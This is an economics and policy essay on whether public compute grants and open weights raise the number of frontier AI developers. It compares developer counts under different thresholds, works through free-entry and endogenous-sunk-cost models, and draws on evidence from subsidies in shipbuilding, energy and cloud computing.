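# How public compute grants and open weights change the number of frontier AI competitors

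## What is a frontier developer, and how many are there?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models and keeps them close to the best one. Any count of frontier developers has to state how close they must be. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google qualify under almost any definition, while Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of the Grok models) and a group of Chinese firms qualify under only some. Joining them costs a great deal of money, much of it for computing power. Governments reduce the cost of trying by giving away or subsidising computing time, and some companies reduce it by publishing finished models for anyone to download.

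Supporters of both practices hope for more competition. The worry is that a larger field would race, meaning that developers would go faster than they would choose to if they decided together, and would put less money, compute, staff and time into making models safe. Both the hope and the worry depend on the assumption that cheaper entry puts more developers at the frontier. It may not, and whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as a frontier developer.

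### Training runs, weights and distillation

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or writing code. A language model of this kind consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been a little better. Doing this over trillions of words takes thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) weeks or months. The field calls this computing power "compute" and measures the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

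Developers then refine the model for particular tasks and teach it to work through problems at length, a stage called post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training, although larger initial training runs still help.

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a short while on new data. The developer can't withdraw the weights once they are out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish this from open source in the older sense, because many releases leave out the training data and full code that outsiders would need to reproduce the model from scratch.

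Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It needs only the stronger model's answers, so it works on closed models too, even if their terms of service forbid it. Distillation also blurs the distinction between training from scratch and building on another firm's model, because a firm can start from random values, without anyone else's weights, and still take much of its training text from a rival's model.

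Governments can provide public compute by letting researchers and small firms apply for free hours on a state-funded machine, or by issuing vouchers that cover some or all of a commercial cloud bill. These forms of public research computing mostly spread a budget over many recipients. A national model programme instead concentrates its budget on a few teams, giving them chips, or money for chips, on condition that they build a domestic model. A programme's total budget therefore doesn't show whether any recipient could train a large model.

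### What a compute grant buys

Grants are usually measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), while estimates of training runs are given in FLOP. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing the chip's speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed a real run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

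training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × operations per second × utilisation

A chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, does 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours, which is generous by the standards of most university groups, provides about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This is just above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a "large-scale" model in *Data on AI Models*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate per GPU-hour, that is about 320 million GPU-hours, or over four months on 100,000 chips.

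Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $50 million, which is consistent with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

When a government announces a number of GPU-hours, the amount of compute is unclear unless it names the chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 of Nvidia's H100s. The formula covers only a single successful run, and developers need more compute for experiments, failed runs, post-training and serving the model to customers.

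### From a grant to a safety budget

The argument that cheap compute and open weights endanger safety has several steps, any one of which can fail while the others hold. The policy lowers the cost of entry, which brings in entrants, organisations that start training their own models. Some entrants reach the frontier. The developers there speed up because they have more rivals, and in their hurry they invest less in safety.

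A policy can leave the cost of entry almost unchanged. A grant may be too small to matter, it may go to a firm that would have bought the compute anyway, or the applicant may lack experienced staff rather than chips. Open weights sharply reduce the cost of offering an AI product but reduce the cost of training a frontier model much less.

Making entry cheaper may not increase the number of developers, either. A start-up that can download a good model for free has less reason to train its own, which it would have to sell in competition with free ones. Academics who receive free GPU-hours mostly want to do research rather than become developers.

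The number of AI companies can grow without any new entrant reaching the frontier, because the leaders can respond by spending more until few others can keep up. This seems to me the step people most often skip in public debate, where they treat "more AI companies" and "more frontier companies" as the same thing.

Having more frontier developers might not speed up AI development. If the existing developers already buy every chip they can get, a new rival can't make them buy more. A developer that falls well behind may also give up or specialise.

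How fast a developer moves and how much it invests in safety can change independently. A developer in a hurry could still raise its safety budget if customers or regulators punish failures severely enough. A developer could also cut its safety staff to save money without changing its release schedule.

Cheap compute can speed up the developers already at the frontier without changing their number, so a subsidy that creates no new competitor may still affect the race.

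### All developers, and those that train from scratch

The middle of the chain is about numbers, and people who quote numbers of AI developers are often counting different things.

The loosest count includes everyone who offers a model. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy economies, the number of developers working on language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rises from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rises from 22 to 453 over the same period. Developers increased about fivefold and models per developer about fourfold, so a count of models would exaggerate the growth in competitors. The brief relies heavily on data from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, and if the developer counts also come from there, some of the increase may just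 be wider coverage. Counting models without any threshold is meaningless for this purpose. Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, many of them adaptations of other people's weights.

Fewer organisations train from scratch, though nobody appears to keep an exact count. The closest is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which leaves out variants and fine-tunes of models already on it. The list has 33 models from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu (now Z AI), Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. It stops in mid-2025, so the number today is surely higher. The count is also uncertain because some developers disclosed too little, and Epoch AI had to infer their models' compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models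 of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list.

Even a current and precise list would be a poor measure of the frontier. Aramco's model is on the list, but I know of no ranking on which Aramco competes with OpenAI. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Yet it scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, against 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, which may have used about seven times the compute. More models also pass a fixed threshold every year as chips improve, and Epoch AI warns that regulators who use one must either cope with the growing number or keep raising the threshold.

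Epoch AI avoids this by defining a "frontier model" as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition has the opposite defect. A count of models in the top ten can't show whether the field is growing, because it stays at ten however many firms compete.

### Developers near the frontier

The OECD brief also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the highest performance available at each price. That number rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and people quote it as a count of frontier developers. But a developer gets onto this frontier by offering the cheapest model at some level of quality, even a low one. A firm with the second-best model in the world is off it if the best one costs less.

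In Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a post from July, six developers had a model scoring above 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of reasoning, coding and office work. Only four of the six are also on the price-quality frontier. The post gives the cost of running a typical task from the index, whereas the OECD uses prices per token (the fragments of words by which providers charge), but the same reasoning applies. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75 a task, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 at $1.04, Moonshot's Kimi K3 57 at $0.94, and Grok 4.5 54 at $0.31. These four models are on the frontier because no higher-scoring model cost less. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ($0.26) and Z AI's GLM-5.2 ($0.32) are not, because both scored 51 and OpenAI's small Luna model matched that score for $0.21. A full list of developers on the frontier would include others with cheap,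 weaker models.

The rise in the OECD's count from 2 to 8 is good evidence that buyers have more competitive offers than before, but weak evidence about how many firms are racing to build the most capable system. According to the brief, a developer stays on the frontier for only a few months.

Counting frontier developers this way requires measuring their distance from the leader, and the count depends mostly on the cut-off. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes the Artificial Analysis scores, had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on 31 October 2026 with 59.4. Anthropic's best model had 58.4 and OpenAI's had 56.9. Meta followed at 49.7 and Moonshot at 46.0, and the next developer was SpaceXAI at 35.0. The table counts developers by their best model, on that day and two weeks earlier.

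| Distance behind the leading model | Developers, 16 October | Developers, 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 4 | 3 |
| 10 points or less | 4 | 4 |
| 15 points or less | 10 | 5 |
| 30 points or less | at least 15 | 11 |

On October 31, one could honestly report either three or eleven frontier developers. Raising the cut-off from 30 points to 31 would have added MiniMax and StepFun, increasing the count of eleven to thirteen.

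The number of developers within 15 points fell by half over the two weeks, almost entirely because Artificial Analysis changed its test rather than because of new models. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models, recorded scores from version 4.3.2 of the index on 24 October and from version 5.0 by 1 November. The new version was much harder for the followers than for the leaders. Z AI's GLM-5.3 fell from 44.8 points on LLMBase in the middle of the month to 31.7 at the end, though the model hadn't changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 rose slightly, from 57.6 to 58.4. I don't know which version is more accurate. Followers may tune their models to well-known tests and so score worse on a new one, or the new version may favour the kind of work that the leaders sell.

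A fixed score is even less stable as a cut-off. Counting developers with a model that scored above 50 gives two in early June, six in mid-July and three at the end of October, although models improved throughout. Kimi K3's score fell from 57 on its release in July to 43.6 by mid-October.

In both versions, a small leading group was clearly separated from the rest. On October 16 the group was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with a six-point gap behind them. On October 31 it was the same four plus Moonshot, which had released a stronger model in between, and the gap was eleven points. If a single number is needed, I would say four or five developers were near the frontier in autumn 2026.

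Measuring how far a developer trails in months avoids some of the trouble, because a revised test rescores old models along with new ones. The lag is the time since the leaders reached the follower's current level. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached in December, so Meta was about four months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May, about six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached that level. A cut-off of five months would count Meta as a frontier developer but not Alibaba. The scores have margins of error of several points in each direction, which is enough to change either result.

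### Developers that could take the lead

The strictest count includes only organisations that could plausibly have the world's best model within about a year. This count matters most for racing, since a leader presumably worries more about being overtaken than about being followed. It is also the hardest to determine from a ranking.

Google's case shows how a strict count based on model rankings can mislead. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Fortune, 2026) reported in early September 2026 that the company's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Its flagship model, due in June, had not been released. A strict count at that point might well have left Google out. Eight weeks later Google had the top model, and the model that had been tenth had fallen to 42nd. Google had the chips, staff and money to lead all along, but a leaderboard doesn't measure those.

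The top-ranked model has continued to change since then. By 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the next day it described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Carbon. The same Anthropic and OpenAI models top Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed first on that index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has stayed first for much more than three months.

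Judged by results, there are three frontier developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held first place on one of these two indices during 2026. Judging by resources gives a slightly larger number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five top frontier developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google. Moonshot's case is more doubtful. It came within three points of the lead in July, which shows that it can follow closely, but not whether it has the compute to lead.

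The four counts are roughly 47 developers in all, at least a dozen that have trained a very large model, four or five near the frontier, and three to five that could lead it. A policy could double the total number of developers without changing how many are near the frontier or could lead it.

### What it costs to stay

Capital spending gives some idea of why the last two numbers are so much smaller. The OECD brief reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. This total doesn't measure the cost of being a frontier developer, because it includes data centres that serve customers, capacity that the firms rent to others (sometimes to rival developers), and some things unrelated to AI. But it does show the scale of the market in which a newcomer has to buy. At the forecast 2026 rate, $1 billion of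 government spending on chips for a domestic developer would equal about thirteen hours of those five firms' capital spending.

The OECD estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of the other OECD countries, and the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

High spending at the top doesn't by itself mean that one or two model developers have the market to themselves. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US agencies treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

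Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150 on this measure, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal firms. Cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need scores 4,174, and advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. Lithography, the printing of the most advanced circuits, scores 10,000 because a single company makes the machines. The model layer is far less concentrated than the chip supply chain, but only slightly less concentrated than cloud computing. The index would presumably be higher for capability than for usage, since people make heavy use of models that are cheap and good enough.

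For public compute programmes, the market shares of chip and cloud suppliers may matter more than the figure for models. Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to a figure the OECD cites, and three providers had 74% of the cloud market. A government that buys compute for a newcomer mostly buys from the incumbents' suppliers, and when chips are scarce, its order may delay another buyer's without increasing the total supply.

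## What decides how many firms a market can hold, and can a subsidy change it?

If a government supplies a newcomer with cheap chips, the effect on the total number of developers also depends on the newcomer's rivals, because they all compete for the same customers. Economists analyze this with a free-entry condition, under which firms keep entering a market until the next one can't expect to earn back its costs.

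### When the cost of entry is fixed

The simplest version uses two numbers. S is customers' total spending over one generation of the product. F is what a firm has to spend before it can sell anything, and it is a sunk cost, meaning the firm can't recover it by leaving the market. The cost of a training run is sunk, but the cost of chips is only partly sunk because a failed developer can sell them or rent them out.

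Suppose also that the firms sell identical products and compete in the way the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838: each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. If customers spend S whatever the price, each of N firms gets S/N in sales and keeps 1/N of that after its running costs. Its gross profit, meaning its profit before paying F, is therefore

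gross profit per firm = S/N²

N appears squared because a new firm takes sales from the others and also pushes down everyone's margin. Entry stops when gross profit has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With S = 100 and F = 4, the market holds five firms, each with sales of 20 and a margin of 20%. A sixth firm would cut each firm's gross profit to 100/36, or about 2.8, which is 1.2 less than the entry cost. A grant of about 1.2 per firm would let the market hold six, at a total cost of 7.3. Seven firms would need almost 2 each, or 13.7 in total.

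The grant has to go to all the firms, including those already in the market. If the government pays only the newcomer, the five others each fall short by 1.2. They will probably stay for a while, because they have already paid for their current products. But when they have to pay F again for the next generation, one of them has reason to drop out, which would leave five firms again, one of them subsidised. AI developers face this decision often, since a model is out of date within months.

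A growing market also makes room for more firms, but the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. Doubling S from 100 to 200 raises the number from five to seven, and reaching ten requires an S of 400.

Having more firms isn't necessarily better for society. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compared free entry with the number of firms a planner would choose if it could limit entry but couldn't make firms charge competitive prices. They proved that in markets for identical products, free entry normally produces more firms than the planner would choose, and never more than one too few. An entrant makes some of its profit by taking customers from existing firms, which then produce less. Society loses the value of that output, but the entrant ignores this loss when deciding whether to pay F.

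The excess can be large. In the example above, five firms enter where three would be best. In an example with a straight-line demand curve, Mankiw and Whinston calculate that seven firms enter where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be best. The waste is proportionally smaller, at 7.8% and 3.8% respectively of the value that the market could have created. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) extended the result to industries with limited increasing returns to scale, where larger producers have somewhat lower unit costs.

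Product variety can reverse the result and leave a market with too few firms. An entrant with a different product gives customers something they value at more than its price, and it can't capture all of that gain as profit, so some worthwhile firms may never enter. Language models are only partly interchangeable, so the theory doesn't settle whether AI has too many developers or too few. The theory also leaves out effects beyond the gains to customers and firms in that market, such as research that other industries can use and the risk of relying on a foreign supplier. A government that cares mainly about its own country may welcome a subsidised firm taking business from foreign competitors.

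### When firms compete on quality

In the example, F stays at 4 however large the market becomes. But a developer of AI models can choose how much to spend, and it has a reason to spend more when there is more to win. The economist John Sutton built a theory around this difference in *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991). He called the kind of cost that firms choose an endogenous sunk cost, because competition within the market determines its size. His main case was advertising, which he studied by comparing twenty food and drink markets across six countries.

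Sutton's theory predicts that a larger market will hold more firms if entry has a fixed cost. But if firms can win customers by outspending each other on quality, they may spend all the extra revenue from growth on quality and leave no room for new entrants. Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared the two kinds of market in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and confirmed most of the predictions. The minimum level of concentration was higher where firms competed through advertising or research, and it fell more slowly as the market grew.

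A small version of the model shows how this works. Give each firm a quality u, and let customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. Under Cournot competition the gross profit of firm i becomes

gross profit of firm i = S × [1 − (N − 1)/(uᵢ × sum of 1/u over all firms)]²

When all firms have the same quality u, the sum is N/u, the bracket equals 1/N, and each firm's gross profit is S/N², as before. If one firm raises its quality above the others', it earns more and they earn less.

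Achieving quality u costs a × u^g/g, where a is the price of inputs such as compute. A 1% improvement in quality raises this cost by about g%.

Each firm improves its product until a little more quality would cost as much as it brings in. Setting the two equal, with all firms at the same quality, gives

a × u^g = 2S × (N − 1)²/N³

Each firm's spending on quality is this amount divided by g. Firms enter until that spending uses up the whole gross profit of S/N². (A minimum cost of entry may come on top, but in a large market it is too small to matter.) So

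S/N² = 2S × (N − 1)²/(g × N³)

S cancels, and rearranging leaves

N + 1/N − 2 = g/2

With g = 4, N + 1/N must equal 4, so N is 2 + √3, or about 3.7. This number doesn't depend on the size of the market. If customers spend ten times as much, firms spend ten times as much on quality, and there is still room for only 3.7 of them. In the fixed-cost example, the same growth would raise the number of firms from five to fifteen.

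Firms come in whole numbers, so 3.7 really means three. The table gives the amounts for S = 100 and g = 4.

| Firms | Gross profit per firm | Spending on quality per firm | Grant needed per firm | Grants in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 18.1 |

Three firms each have 3.7 left after paying for quality. A fourth would put all of them at a loss.

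### Cheaper compute and lump-sum grants

A government can subsidise these firms in two ways: by lowering the price of compute or by handing over a fixed sum.

A lower compute price for everyone doesn't change the number of firms, because it changes a, which doesn't appear in the condition for N. If the price halves, each firm buys twice as much compute for the same money, and with g = 4, quality rises by about 19%. The same happens if the state pays half of every compute bill. Firms spend the same amount of their own money, total spending doubles, and all the public money goes into better models.

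A discount for one chosen newcomer changes which firms compete, but not how many. Suppose three firms pay full price and a fourth, the newcomer, pays half. By the same equations, the newcomer builds the best model, about 35% better than the others, and each of the other three spends nearly one and a half times its gross profit. One of them has to leave, after which the three remaining firms, including the newcomer, can all make a profit. This outcome may be all that a government backing a national champion wants.

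A lump-sum grant works better, because it raises a firm's income without making quality any cheaper. If every firm receives a grant worth 10% of its gross profit, the condition becomes

N + 1/N − 2 = 1.1 × g/2

and N rises from 3.73 to 3.95. In whole firms that is still three. The fourth firm needs 12.5% and the fifth 60%.

These grants are not impossibly large as a share of gross profit, but gross profit grows with the market. If S rises tenfold and the grant stays the same in dollars, the grant falls from 10% of gross profit to 1%, and N drops back to 3.75. If the cost of entry were fixed, a grant that made room for one more firm would keep doing so as the market grew, but here the government has to raise the grant in line with private spending to keep the extra firm.

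The calculation also assumes that the recipients try to keep up. In the four-firm case, each firm only breaks even after receiving the grant, so it would do better to keep the money and build nothing, or to build something cheaper for a different market. A grant meant to produce frontier developers would therefore need conditions on what the recipient builds, and someone able to check that the recipient meets them.

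### How well the model fits AI

This is an illustration, with g set to 4 to make the arithmetic easy. The market holds 2.6 firms if g is 2 and 5.8 if g is 8. The 3.7 firms at g = 4 is close to the four or five developers near the frontier in autumn 2026, but that is a coincidence. Measuring g is also hard, because quality here means what customers will pay for, and benchmark scores capture that only roughly.

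A better test is whether AI has the features that drive the result. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an industry with most of them. Developing a model has a high fixed cost, adapting it to each use adds a smaller one, and running it is cheap by comparison. One model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread its costs over a very wide market. The paper cites estimates that the compute used for leading models had grown 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years, and spending on it about threefold a year, even as chips became cheaper. This fits the economic model's prediction that a fall in *a* leads to more compute rather than smaller budgets. It isn't proof, because budgets would also have grown if investors had become more optimistic.

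Their account also shows the difference between a fixed standard and a moving one. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote on paired answers. GPT-4's quality in March 2023 was a fixed standard, and the cost of reaching it kept falling, so more firms could afford it, in line with the simple formula. But the leaders had also advanced by then, and OpenAI alone had released seven updates.

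Korinek and Vipra are less definite than the model about whether the number of leading firms will shrink. They argue that rising investment requirements reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market is also growing, and they think it is unclear which effect will be stronger. In Sutton's theory, investment and market size can't diverge for long, because firms set their budgets by what they expect to earn. This is a reason to expect neither a monopoly nor a large number of firms.

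The market may hold fewer firms than the formula gives. Korinek and Vipra observed that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which made the market look close to Bertrand competition, where firms undercut each other until margins vanish. Firms that compete this hard earn less than S/N², so the market can hold fewer of them once investors want their money back. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms lost money for years in the hope of being the survivor. On this view, some of today's developers exist only because investors are betting on a larger market later. They also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. A strong enough loop would make quality cheaper for the leader than for its rivals, so the symmetric model above would no longer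 apply.

Other features of the industry allow for more firms. Some developers don't depend on income from their models. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra point out that giving its Llama models away didn't threaten that income. An owner with other profits, or a state, can keep a developer going long after it would have to leave under the free-entry condition. Many customers are also content with a model that is cheap and good enough. Akimitsu's usage figures suggest that customers spread their use over more developers than can stay at the frontier.

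xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best case for thinking that money alone buys a place at the top. It had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, and Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend the requisite amounts. Staying there has been harder, and by the end of October 2026 the company, now SpaceXAI, ranked well behind the leaders.

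Inflection, another well-funded start-up, had trained one of the large models on Epoch AI's list. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing contributed substantially to all three deals.

Competition drives up researchers' salaries as well as the cost of chips. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer to work where there is a lot of compute and other good researchers. A newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them from the leaders. A compute grant may make the newcomer a more attractive employer, but it doesn't cover those salaries.

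### What support for entry did elsewhere

Theory does not settle how large these effects are, but economists have measured them in industries with better data than AI. Three useful bodies of work cover a huge industrial policy, a programme of small grants, and a sudden fall in the price of computing.

Support for Chinese shipbuilding was by far the largest of the three. From 2006 China offered shipyards cheap coastal land, quick licences, cheap loans and cheap steel. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) estimated the subsidies from changes in shipyards' costs after the policy began, because they had no record of what the government paid. They used data on yards in China, Japan and South Korea to model when shipyards enter, invest and close, and ran the model with and without the subsidies. They put the total for 2006 to 2013 at 624 billion yuan ($91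 billion), almost half of the Chinese industry's revenue over those years. More than two-thirds of it went to helping new yards enter. In the main shipbuilding provinces, the state covered between 51% and 64% of the cost of entry.

With the subsidies, 143 yards entered over those eight years. The model estimates that 64 would have entered without them. Concentration among Chinese yards fell from 1,200 to below 500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, equivalent to going from about eight equal firms to more than twenty. Shipbuilding resembles the fixed-cost example more than AI does, because the technology was mature, margins were thin, and no yard could win the market by outspending the rest on quality. So a government can raise the number of competitors when the cost of entry is fairly fixed and the government pays more than half of that cost.

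The grants studied in Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) are much closer in size to a typical compute grant. The US Department of Energy gives small technology firms up to $150,000 to test an idea, enough to rent 75,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there will be. A firm just above the cut-off should therefore be much like one just below it, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. In Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%.

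Howell tested whether investors treated the award as a mark of quality. The officials' rankings had no relation to how well firms did later, so a sensible investor would have learned little from them. More likely, the money paid for a prototype that convinced investors. Free GPU-hours could plausibly do the same for a start-up with an untested idea about training models.

These results cover only existing firms that had applied, so they don't show that the number of energy companies rose. Howell and her colleagues did look at entry for a different subsidy, the tax credits that many US states give to people who invest in start-ups. Her later research summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that the credits increased the number of these investments by about 18% but had no apparent effect on how many high-tech firms started up. Much of the money went into deals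 that would have happened anyway, or to firms with little prospect of growth.

The closest parallel to cheap compute for AI is Amazon's decision in 2006 to rent out computing by the hour, which meant internet start-ups no longer had to buy servers before they had customers. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared start-ups in the sectors that gained most, such as online software and retail, with start-ups in other sectors, before and after the change. The average first round of venture funding fell by 20% in the affected sectors. The number of new companies each investor backed per year nearly doubled, and the founders were younger and less experienced.

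### Which entrants lasted

The same studies are much less encouraging about what happened next.

Many of the subsidised Chinese shipyards were small and expensive to run. Barwick and colleagues found that new yards were more likely to have no work than those from before 2005 (74% against 56%). Just under half of the entry subsidies went to yards more efficient than the median, compared with 82% of production subsidies. Ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 the government stopped approving new yards. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak. The slump would have closed some yards anyway, so the fall is only partly evidence against the subsidies.

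Barwick and colleagues also found that each yuan of entry subsidy added only 0.32 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders, compared with 0.50 for production subsidies and 0.74 for investment subsidies. Together, the three returned 0.18 yuan per yuan spent, because each kept firms in business that another had drawn into the industry. Much as Mankiw and Whinston's reasoning would suggest, about 70% of the growth in Chinese output came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards, though few of those yards closed.

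Cheap cloud computing had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Ewens and colleagues found that investors didn't increase their follow-up funding in line with the number of first investments, and that start-ups in the affected sectors became more likely to fail. The most telling result for AI is that companies that lasted three years or more had raised as much money in total as similar companies did before cheap cloud computing. Renting servers let a company test demand for its product cheaply, but if it succeeded, it still had to pay for growth. Dropbox, the file-storage company, kept its users' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money.

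Most of the cost of training a frontier model comes after the early experiments. A start-up can test an idea on a small model with a few thousand GPU-hours, but it then has to pay as much as anyone else to train the large one. If AI follows the pattern of cloud computing, free compute will lead to more attempts without making it any cheaper to stay near the frontier.

More attempts could still matter, though. Among the start-ups that raised a second round, valuations rose by nearly 20% more between rounds than at comparable start-ups in other sectors. Ewens and colleagues take this as a sign that investors were backing more companies with a small chance of becoming very large. A programme that paid for a hundred cheap experiments could be worthwhile if one of them grew into a lasting competitor, and averages over a few years would hardly show it. But Ewens and colleagues also found that investment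 shifted away from complex technologies and towards ideas that are quick and cheap to test. In AI, that would presumably favour applications over new general-purpose models.

The evidence on whether the energy grants helped firms survive is mixed. Howell's 2014 draft reported no robust effect on survival, while NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, a summary of the published version, lists survival among the large positive effects. The evidence on growth is clearer. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) linked the applicants to census records and found that the $150,000 grant left firms with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would otherwise have had. Gains of that size matter to a small firm but are far too small to make it an industry leader.

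First-round winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, but Howell found that it had no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Part of the explanation is that the larger grant tended to miss the firms with the best prospects. Almost 40% of the winners never applied for it, and firms with venture capital were over-represented among those that didn't, partly because the rules discouraged changes of strategy and excluded firms that were mostly owned by investors. An AI programme could easily repeat the mistake, since a developer close to the frontier has usually taken a lot of outside money and changed its plans more than once.

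Howell recommends giving more small grants to young firms and no longer funding the same firms through several stages. This makes sense for promoting innovation in general, but it is poor advice for getting one more firm to the frontier, because small grants don't pay for large training runs.

The shipbuilding results suggest concentrating support on a few well-chosen firms. In 2013 China began to reserve its support for yards on a "White List". Barwick and colleagues estimated that limiting production and investment subsidies to the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 0.71 yuan in profit per yuan spent, compared with 0.37 for subsidising every yard. They could match 56 of the White List yards to their data, and only 31 of those were among the 56 most profitable. The government had favoured state-owned firms. It also had years of production records to guide its choice, which a government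 choosing an AI developer usually lacks.

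## Has shared public research computing produced frontier developers?

Most public computing for AI resembles the small energy grants more than the shipyard subsidies, because governments divide it among hundreds of research projects. None of the developers near the frontier in autumn 2026 appears to have started out on shared public computing. Two large developers further back, France's Mistral and China's Huawei, have used public machines, but both also had plenty of funding from elsewhere.

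### The schemes in late 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing government supercomputers and on cloud services that companies donate. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculated the pilot's capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly what 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional.

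NAIRR has since become permanent, but with little new money for chips. The task force that planned it estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will run a single portal, coordinate the suppliers and help users, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF is also spending $100 million on ten state and regional hubs. The $100 million pays for coordination and training, and the hubs' members have to bring their own computing, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from Granted, which sells grant-writing software.

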